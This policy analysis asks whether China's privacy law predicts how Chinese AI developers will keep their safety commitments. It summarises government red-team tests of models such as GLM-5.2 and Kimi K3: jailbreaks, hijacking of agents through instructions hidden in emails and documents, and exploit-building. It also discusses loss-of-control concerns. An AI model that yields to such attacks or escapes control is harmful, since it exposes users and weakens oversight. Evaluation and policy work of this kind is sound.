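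CAICT and the payments company Ant Group also tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found sensitive material in 6% of its reasoning processes, the steps it works through before answering. In another test, a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. CAICT didn't name that model, and ChinAI notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. Customers therefore can't avoid the two high-risk coding models, and journalists can't ask their developers what they have fixed.

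The 2026 assessments could be more useful to outsiders. CAICT invited companies to register their products for testing in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests cover coding models, agents, AI smartphones and the platforms that companies use to build large models. CAICT has also published second-quarter benchmark results for agents, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. But registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away.

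A research centre led by the industry ministry is developing a second state benchmark. On 13 July 2026 it invited companies and experts to help, as Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre said existing frameworks couldn't meet the needs of safety governance. Its benchmark will cover 31 risks and evaluate models for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None of these six headings refers directly to weapons or loss of control, though the 31 risks may include them. Companies will help write a test they may later have to take, which could make it more realistic but also gives them a chance to keep awkward questions out.

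The best Chinese work on severe risks has come from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its safety study of about 20 models reached conclusions similar to those of Western researchers, according to Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*. But the study is weak evidence about commercial developers, because the laboratory tested their models from outside.

### An American test of GLM-5.2

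The US government ran the most detailed public test of a Chinese signatory's safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, examined GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai released it in June 2026. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable model of this kind at its release. Z.ai had reported no safeguard results of its own.

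Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards.

| Subject | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, asked plainly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | GLM-5.2 refused most of them |
| Building software exploits | 10 tasks with many steps and no openly malicious purpose | It never refused |
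| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without jailbreaks | It answered more often than US models but less often than other Chinese models |
| Hijacking an agent | Instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks | No attack succeeded |

GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. The public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which left those answers of little use to an attacker. It also resisted CAISI's custom-made hijacking attacks longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models. The exploit result is harder to judge because security professionals also build exploits to show that a flaw is real, and a model that refused all such work could not help them do this.

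CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI and restricts its access to advanced chips, so it has an interest in finding fault with Chinese models. Several of its findings favour Z.ai, which makes deliberate bias less likely. CAISI's main safeguard tests are private, so nobody else can repeat them exactly. Its 30 hacking requests are a small sample, and its biology test measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, but not whether the answers were correct.

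The comparison with American models also needs care, because CAISI tested those with their developers' extra filters but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any. This is the right test of what people get when they download the model, but Z.ai's online service may block more. People who download an open-weight model can also remove its tendency to refuse, so CAISI regards its results as a lower bound on how easily they could misuse it.

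Z.ai has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, so nobody outside Z.ai can check whether a model that builds exploits on request has crossed the company's limit.

Other test results vary widely among Chinese developers and don't consistently match who had signed safety commitments. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports on tests by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software. MiniMax's M2 model resisted every jailbreak, as did Anthropic's Claude 4.5, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42% and Alibaba's QwQ-32B only 32%. MiniMax had signed both sets of commitments and Moonshot wasn't among the first signatories of either, but Alibaba, whose model did worst, had signed the Chinese commitments. A different Alibaba model scored 84%, so models from the same company can also differ widely in safety.

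### Work that the public doesn't see

Chinese developers certainly do some testing that they don't publish. As the Future of Life Institute explains in its summary of Chinese rules, a national standard sets out how to do the compulsory security assessments. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies follow it because regulators use it to judge compliance. Much of the paperwork goes to officials and is never made public, so a developer with no published safety results may still have given its regulator extensive results.

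That file probably contains little about severe risks. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI. A draft standard in Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of large models, but its detailed testing requirements cover only cyberattacks. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, Chinese regulation doesn't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

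Safety research is easier to see. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), so the rise is stronger evidence about Chinese science than about whether companies are keeping their promise to do research. The count also can't show whether any developer changed a model because of a paper.

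Police inspections now provide some evidence on the promises about data and infrastructure security. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published the results of a year spent inspecting registered AI models and services. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal 2026). More than 200 services hadn't implemented China's compulsory cybersecurity protection scheme.

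The bureau didn't name any companies or say how many it had inspected, so the signatories may have done better or worse than the rest. But the faults were in areas where the promises largely repeat Chinese law. If so many companies fall short of rules that the police enforce, a promise to follow similar rules is weak evidence that a company follows them.

### How other Seoul signatories have kept their promises

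Seven of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed the Seoul Commitments, which required them to have safety frameworks by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had one by June 2026. China's Z.ai and France's Mistral did not, so they were still in breach 16 months after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek have no framework either, but they did not sign the commitments.

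Existing frameworks have led companies to publish uncomfortable findings. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model reached the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers before safeguards, and judged the risk after safeguards to be moderate or lower. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for both biological and cyber capabilities, one step below "Critical". Readers can dispute these judgements because Meta and OpenAI published their reasoning, which DeepSeek did not do for V4.

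Law now accounts for some of this openness. California requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new model. The institute also links American companies' recent framework updates to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU. Some American developers published safety results before these laws existed, but part of the difference between American and Chinese disclosure may come from what each government requires.

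Western signatories have a poorer record on the promise to stop, which makes no exception for competition. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic, for example, replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. One expert on the Institute's panel thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

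The same experts found weaknesses in how the frameworks work. Few thresholds are numerical, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. xAI has no procedure for linking a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had been using the model widely.

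OpenAI, a Western developer, did pause some of its work in 2026. After an incident at the company that summer, the attorneys general of 15 American states wrote that it had failed to confirm that its testing environment was secure and isolated. The newsletter Last Week in AI reports that OpenAI then disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards. Because the pause was short and followed an incident, it's weak evidence that OpenAI would halt a dangerous model in advance. We know about the pause only because OpenAI disclosed it. A Chinese developer could have paused training too without anyone outside the company or the government finding out.

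## Whether the privacy law is a good model for reading the AI commitments

The case for reading the AI commitments through the privacy law rests on four premises:

1. The Chinese AI Safety Commitments derive from a foreign model.
2. What their drafters left out and added follows the state's priorities.
3. With the PIPL, practice followed the state's priorities and not the purpose of the European original.
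4. AI safety resembles data protection in the respects that produced this result.

If all four claims are true, an observer who wants to predict what Chinese developers will do should study what the Chinese state wants from AI and pay much less attention to what the companies promised. The claims about borrowing, priorities and past practice are roughly right once narrowed. The claim that AI safety resembles data protection is right about publishing and outside scrutiny but mostly wrong about the dangers. The Chinese state had reasons to avoid privacy rules that would bind it, but an AI system that escaped control or helped somebody make a pathogen would threaten the state too.

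### Where the AI text came from

The order of subjects in the AI commitments and their closing promise about society's problems suggest a foreign model, but much of the detail comes from Chinese security law. The commitments therefore seem to borrow more in their list of subjects than in their clauses. The PIPL, by contrast, took whole mechanisms from the GDPR, such as the rules for joint handlers.

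China also has more influence over AI rules than it had over privacy rules in 2021, when it was adapting principles that others had settled decades earlier. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese bodies have led work on 29 general standards and 49 for particular uses, such as smart cities. China has also worked with other countries on a guideline about generative AI risks, including deepfakes and model poisoning. The figures come from the Chinese regulator that coordinates this work, and they don't show how widely the standards are used. Still, future similarities between Chinese and foreign AI rules may come from joint drafting or Chinese influence.

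The argument is only slightly weaker if the commitments were not borrowed from a foreign model, because state priorities could shape a home-grown text just as easily. The foreign model is mainly evidence of what the drafters knew. Without that evidence, the drafters might have left out the red lines by oversight.

### Whether the omissions follow state priorities

The commitments fit the priorities of late 2024 well, because the drafters left out the only part of the Seoul system that could stop a product, and most of what they added repeats duties the state already enforced.

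"State priorities" can explain almost anything. If the drafters had included red lines, we could have explained them by saying that the Party values control. To avoid fitting the priorities to the outcome, we need to identify them from other documents before looking at what companies do.

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 is a good candidate. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the plan concentrates on putting AI to productive use, but also calls for safety monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. The only specific risks it names in that context are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, though it repeatedly discusses AI's effect on jobs. If the plan's priorities predict enforcement, Chinese authorities would probably press companies hard on training data and synthetic media, and much less on biological weapons or deceptive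 models. The police inspections of training data published in December 2026 fit this prediction, but they are only one case and therefore weak evidence for it.

Priorities also change. In late 2025, Concordia AI found that experts were driving the discussion of frontier risks at China's main internet conference, while the official accounts of its opening and plenary sessions didn't address AI safety. By July 2026, Xi Jinping was publicly discussing loss of control over AI. A prediction based on 2024 priorities may therefore already be out of date.

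### What practice under the privacy law followed

Regulators pursued DiDi and thousands of apps, while officials never publicly acknowledged the Shanghai police leak. This contrast is the best evidence that officials applied the PIPL according to the state's priorities.

However, the premise draws too sharp a contrast between those priorities and the GDPR's purpose. The GDPR protects people from both companies and governments, and Chinese practice has partly served the aim of protecting them from companies. Inspectors made apps add account-deletion buttons, and a Vipshop customer won access to his file. Chinese practice departed furthest from the GDPR's purpose where that purpose was to restrain the state. A more accurate premise would be that Chinese practice followed the GDPR's purpose to the extent that the state shared it.

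With this correction, we would expect from the privacy law that companies will carry out the AI promises the state cares about and neglect the others, where before we would have expected the commitments to be empty. We then need to know how far the Chinese state shares the Seoul Commitments' purpose of preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

### Why AI safety might resemble data protection

The privacy law and the AI commitments involve many of the same institutions and companies. The CAC oversees both personal data and the main AI safety framework, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have long had to follow its data rules. In an interview with *Legal Daily* (2026), Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, says that China can govern AI with tools it developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. If officials do so, they will probably also keep their enforcement habits,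 such as inspection campaigns and private warnings.

The state's main concern has also been similar. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. Privacy, discrimination and employment have been secondary concerns.

Companies seem to focus on what regulators check. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around Shanghai's World AI Conference (WAIC), found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If so, and if regulators mostly check content and data, companies will give little attention to promises about other risks, which would explain why Chinese developers publish so few tests for severe dangers.

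Language may add to the problem. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin. A company could therefore try in good faith to keep a promise about AI safety by improving its firewalls and content filters, and still do nothing about the risks that worried the Seoul signatories.

These similarities are real, but they concern how China regulates. The PIPL's results also depended on who the rules would restrain, who was angry and who could find out about violations, and AI safety looks rather different on those points.

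### A law with fines and a promise without them

Companies that break the PIPL can face heavy fines, while the AI commitments carry no penalty. Most of what we know about the PIPL in practice concerns which companies regulators inspected, fined or left alone. We can't learn much from this about what companies do when nobody has the power to punish them.

This difference seems to make the privacy law too optimistic a model. Many apps didn't offer a way to delete an account even though the law required it, so their operators would be unlikely to spend money on a promise that nobody enforces.

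A defender of the analogy could reply that Chinese pledges often lead to regulation. The industry alliance's earlier pledges contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company that expects this to happen again has a reason to prepare. This is a good argument, but the company will prepare for the rules it expects. If it expects questions about its training data, it will clean that data and may never test whether its model can help make a nerve agent.

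Voluntary action can also be better evidence of a company's motives than obedience to a law, since a company may obey the PIPL only to avoid a fine. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Chinese commitments did not specifically require a delay. It probably put Z.ai at some disadvantage, because the company depends on outside developers choosing its open models over those of its rivals.

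It was a limited sacrifice, however. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, which would help defenders, but conceded that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Z.ai may also have wanted good publicity or feared a reaction from Chinese or foreign officials. A company indifferent to misuse would have had little reason to delay, so the delay is some evidence that the commitments aren't hollow, but it isn't clear evidence that Z.ai would cancel a dangerous model.

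### An established model and a new one

European courts and regulators had already worked out what many of the GDPR's rules meant when China adopted the PIPL, so observers could measure Chinese practice against those interpretations. But the Chinese companies signed their AI commitments before the first Seoul safety frameworks were due, when nobody knew what good compliance would look like.

In 2025, AI Frontiers called global compliance with the Seoul Commitments patchy and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. But leading American developers have also weakened their promises to pause. If a Chinese company released a risky model because a competitor was about to release a similar one, it would be using a freedom that some American companies have also kept.

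A gap between the Seoul text and what Chinese developers do is therefore weak evidence of a specifically Chinese pattern. It is fairer to compare them with other signatories. Chinese developers still do worse than the leading American ones, particularly in what they publish, but by less than a comparison with the Seoul text alone would suggest.

The analogy can still hold despite this objection if it predicts how Chinese companies fall short. Commercial pressure alone would lead companies everywhere to weaken promises that are expensive to keep. If the privacy precedent applies, Chinese companies will also do more than others on matters their government cares about, such as political content. Evidence that they do would support the analogy even if developers in every country were breaking promises.

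### Whom the rules would restrain

The most serious objection to the analogy is that the PIPL omits or loosens many of the GDPR rules that would have restrained the Chinese government, whereas the Seoul Commitments restrain AI developers. A Chinese official who wants to keep power has little reason to want a private company's model to escape the company's control or teach terrorists to make weapons.

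The Chinese state has also begun to treat these dangers as its own problem. Sheehan and Singer found that the 2025 version of TC260's safety framework warned that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI. The framework proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data, using "circuit breakers" in extreme situations and leaving the final decision to humans. Sheehan and Singer observe that the Party, too, would have no control over an AI that was outside human control.

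Concern about losing control of AI has reached China's top leaders. Zheng Nanning, an expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer about losing control of self-improving AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In January 2026, Xi mentioned loss of control while discussing future technologies in general. His speech at the World AI Conference that July contains his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference.

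But she doubts that this reflects the same worry AI safety researchers have. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, sees a meaningful change in China's position but leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic. Chinese models were catching up with American ones, and sounding responsible helps a country that wants to sell its models abroad.

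The usual reply to the objection is that growth and rivalry with the United States may outweigh safety even when the danger threatens the state. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. Webster's analysis of open-weight models shows how this could be a deliberate policy. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and users around the world. The usual Silicon Valley estimate puts the leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the best American ones, so Chinese officials can expect the Americans to run into new dangers first. The officials could then block the next Chinese release or require safeguards.

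That strategy works only if warning signs appear and the follower reacts in time. It would fail if a Chinese model caused the first disaster, or if Chinese developers took the lead. Webster also mentions that China's reputation would suffer if people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, and compares this to the recriminations over Covid.

The reply shows that the state's interest in safety may not be decisive yet. The analogy with privacy still fails, because the two conflicts of interest develop differently. Letting courts annul surveillance rules would take some power from the Party every year. A limit on dangerous models slows economic growth, but the state gains more from the limit as the models become more dangerous. We should therefore expect Chinese practice on severe AI risks to become stricter as capabilities increase, but we have no similar reason to expect the PIPL to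 bind the security services more tightly.

A government can also want to prevent disasters without wanting to tell the public about them. The Chinese government could require every developer to test whether its models help with biological weapons, read the results, stop a release and keep all of this secret. In that case, the privacy law is a poor guide to whether companies will test. It is a better guide to whether they will publish their thresholds or explain their decisions to outsiders, because publication would let foreigners and Chinese citizens question decisions that the Party may prefer to make privately.

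The analogy also works better for the state's own use of AI. An unreliable system could harm the police and the military, but rules requiring them to disclose its risks would limit their freedom. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public in China, so they don't cover models an organisation uses internally. The PIPL's separate rules for state organs suggest that any future AI safety law will also treat the government more leniently than companies.

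### Who is angry about AI

If Jia is right that public anger helped drive the privacy rules, there may be less pressure for rules on severe AI risks. Those risks have no equivalent of Xu Yuyu, the student cheated out of her tuition money, and few people will complain to a regulator about a model that might one day help somebody make a virus.

Where people already feel the effects of AI, the Chinese state responds much as Jia would predict. The Five-Year Plan promises retraining and help for workers, and the legislature discussed deepfake fraud at its 2026 session. China has also issued rules on AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional company. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. The government softened several other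 requirements before issuing the rules, so public worry about children didn't override every other consideration.

This supports the analogy for everyday harms. For severe risks, it suggests the PIPL may be too optimistic a precedent, since one of the main forces behind the law is missing. Chinese leaders' scientific advisers, such as Zheng, are another source of pressure. They can persuade the government before a disaster happens, but they can't embarrass it as easily as millions of app users can.

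A serious incident could anger the public very quickly. Chinese policy already allows for this kind of response. A contributor to a separate DigiChina forum on the Five-Year Plan describes its "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and intervene quickly when concrete risks emerge. That approach is sensible for apps that collect too much data, because the regulator can order them to stop. It is riskier for open-weight models because, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, the release of a dangerous model is irreversible.

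### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside the government can inspect a database like the one that leaked in Shanghai to see whether the police follow the PIPL, but anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it.

British and American officials tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model was well behind the best American ones. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from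 trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

Foreign governments can therefore discover some weak safeguards in Chinese models without China's help. A developer that wants foreign customers has a reason to fix a fault once it is public. In an October 2026 headline, Concordia AI reported curbs on the use of Kimi for cyber offence. The change came three months after the British and American test, though Moonshot may have made it for other reasons.

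Outside testing can show how a model behaves, but not whether managers saw a warning before releasing it, whether the company has a threshold, or what its unreleased models can do. The Seoul promises about thresholds and accountability cover these matters, and an outsider would have much the same difficulty checking them as checking the police database.

Open access may also shrink. Webster notes that Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series closed, probably for business reasons, before returning to open weights with Qwen 3.8. China has introduced export controls on AI, although Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases. If leading Chinese developers closed their models, foreign testers would depend on whatever access the companies chose to sell.

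### The planned AI law and safety standards

The PIPL's closest counterpart in AI is likely to be a law that China hasn't passed yet. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering AI systems from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as companies likely to fall under the rules but gives no timetable.

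The timing of a national AI law is uncertain. The government announced plans for one in 2023, and Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported that the State Council would send a draft to the legislature that year. In March 2026, Concordia AI saw no sign that a comprehensive law was imminent. Two months later, the State Council again put the law on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The legislature's own 2026 plan was less definite. *Legal Daily* reported that it directed the responsible bodies to research and draft AI legislation but set no date for legislators to consider it.

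There was also a long wait before the PIPL moved quickly, and scholars are doing similar preparatory work for the AI law. At least four groups have written drafts. *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, mentions a draft led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and another led by Zhang Linghan, both with provisions relevant to frontier safety. Scholars at Nanjing University and Zhejiang University have since written their own.

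These drafts suggest the likely priorities. A scholars' draft from March 2024, translated as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), lists promoting technological innovation as its first purpose, whereas the PIPL begins with protecting people's rights and interests. A different expert draft from April 2024, which Akin Gump summarises, would require a licence for AI activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest. Licensing could let officials stop a dangerous model, a decision the AI commitments leave entirely to companies.

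The official AI law may owe less to foreign models than the PIPL did. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesperson said the law should offer a plan for governing AI with Chinese characteristics, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to move China's existing rules on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessments into higher-level law. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) lists this among the priorities for the next three to five years. Such a law would mainly strengthen tools that Chinese regulators already use.

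The standards may have practical effects sooner. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its safety framework into binding technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after the first version of the framework, and it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks ten days after the second version.

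The subjects of these standards still fit the older priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists TC260's priority areas for 2026:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- services in which AI imitates a person
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

The work on agents and guardrails could cover severe risks, but none of the six headings is specifically about weapons or loss of control. At the first meeting of TC260's AI safety working group in March, Zhou Bowen, who leads Shanghai AI Laboratory, urged the group to anticipate frontier risks. Guidelines published in 2025 for responding to AI emergencies mentioned these risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

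In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at a CAC technical centre says that China urgently needs regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. A researcher at a Chinese internet institute describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This would go well beyond the AI commitments, which don't provide for any verification.

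Regulators may not need a new statute to require tests for severe risks. The speaker in *AI Policy in China* points out that developers already submit self-assessments when they register algorithms. If regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to assess that risk in the same filing, and the public might never see the assessment.

The PIPL should be a better guide to the planned law than to the commitments, because the planned law would come from the same legislature as the PIPL and carry penalties. We could reasonably expect it to set detailed duties for companies, give the executive wide discretion, treat state bodies leniently and create no independent regulator. It is harder to predict from the PIPL whether the law will require companies to test for severe risks, because in this case the state may itself want to reduce those risks.

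### Other Chinese rules as a check

The PIPL is only one case, so a pattern found in it may be an accident. China's Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since August 2008, also has a European model. Its ban on abusing a dominant market position follows the EU treaty's and lists similar abuses, such as unfair pricing, tying and discrimination between customers. The maximum fine for an abuse was 10% of a company's annual sales, as in the EU.

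The drafters protected the state's interests in this law too. Article 7 of the original text protected the lawful business of state-controlled companies in industries vital to the economy or national security. Officials reviewing a merger had to consider its effect on national economic development. One chapter banned government bodies from using their powers to restrict competition, but an agency that broke this rule answered mainly to its superior, much as under the PIPL.

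For 12 years, regulators hardly used China's antitrust law against the country's big internet companies. In December 2020 the leadership called for stronger antitrust enforcement, and four months later the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about US$2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. The legislature didn't amend the law until 2022, so regulators fined Alibaba under the same text that was in force when they left it alone. The change in priorities also brought Chinese practice closer to the European model, since regulators can punish the same conduct under EU law. The case supports the corrected premise about the PIPL, that Chinese practice follows the purpose of the foreign model to the extent that the state shares that purpose.

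China's rules on recommendation algorithms test a different part of the argument because they are largely home-grown. The CAC and three other agencies brought them into force in March 2022, when the EU had proposed some rules on recommendations but hadn't yet adopted them. The Chinese rules let users switch off personalised recommendations and ban unreasonable price discrimination. They also require platforms to protect delivery workers, after a public outcry over algorithms that pushed them to rush. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the CAC.

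Chinese officials have applied these rules much as they applied the PIPL, even though they had no European text to reinterpret. The duty to register depends on a service's political influence, and in late 2024 the CAC led a campaign against manipulated trending lists, price discrimination and poor treatment of delivery workers. Selective borrowing may therefore explain the wording of Chinese rules better than it explains their enforcement.

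Together with the PIPL, these cases make it more likely that priorities predict practice across Chinese technology regulation. They are not independent evidence, because they come from one political system and overlapping agencies. All three are also binding rules, and none deals mainly with physical disasters.

Civil aviation is a useful contrast because a crash harms the state as well as the passengers. After a poor safety record in the 1990s, China adopted much of American aviation practice, and it had no fatal airliner crash between August 2010 and March 2022. The state shared the purpose of the foreign rules and adopted their substance as well as their form. But three years after the 2022 crash, which killed 132 people, the Chinese regulator still hadn't published a final report. Aviation differs from AI in many ways, including that it has had agreed methods for measuring safety for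 decades. But it shows that China can adopt foreign safety rules and implement them seriously while keeping embarrassing findings private.

### Telling hollow, adapted and sincere adoption apart

Adoption is hollow if signing the commitments changes nothing. It is adapted if companies carry out the parts that serve the state's priorities. It is sincere if they reduce severe risks even when this is expensive and no official has asked them to. The following observations would help distinguish the three.

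| What to observe | Hollow | Adapted | Sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with weapons | Companies don't run them | Companies run them when regulators ask and file the results privately | Companies run them unasked and publish enough for others to check |
| A model with a dangerous capability | The company releases it on schedule | The company delays it when officials object | The company delays or cancels it on its own initiative |
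| The next version of the commitments | The drafters keep the vague "risk baselines" | The drafters add thresholds that the government sets | The drafters add published thresholds and a promise to stop |
| Repeated outside tests of open models | Safeguards don't improve | Political filters improve more than safeguards against weapons | Safeguards against severe misuse improve, including in English |
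| Company safety teams | They exist on paper | They prepare files for regulators | They can delay a release, and have done so |

Outsiders can make some of these observations more easily than others. They can repeat the model tests every few months and compare the results with those from American models. They can read the next version of the commitments on the day it comes out. ByteDance created a safety department in 2026, according to a Concordia AI headline, but outsiders can't tell from this whether the department can overrule a product manager.

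Secret testing is the hardest case, because a company that files its results privately looks much like one that does no tests. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing summaries without names, as CAICT has done with some of its own results. A less direct sign of testing would be a Chinese model that became much better at refusing dangerous biology questions without any public explanation, since somebody would presumably have tested it.

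For the same reason, Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 doesn't clearly support one reading. It is evidence against hollow adoption, but the choice between the other two depends on whether officials asked for the delay. A company may also keep its weights private simply to sell access to the model, which can look like caution.

The most informative test would be a clear conflict between safety and the state's other priorities. Suppose a Chinese developer had a model that could beat its American rivals, officials were eager to announce it, and the company's own tests showed that it could help a novice make a pathogen. The privacy law would have been a poor guide to the company's behaviour if it held the model back and explained why, but a rather good one if it waited for an official order before doing so.
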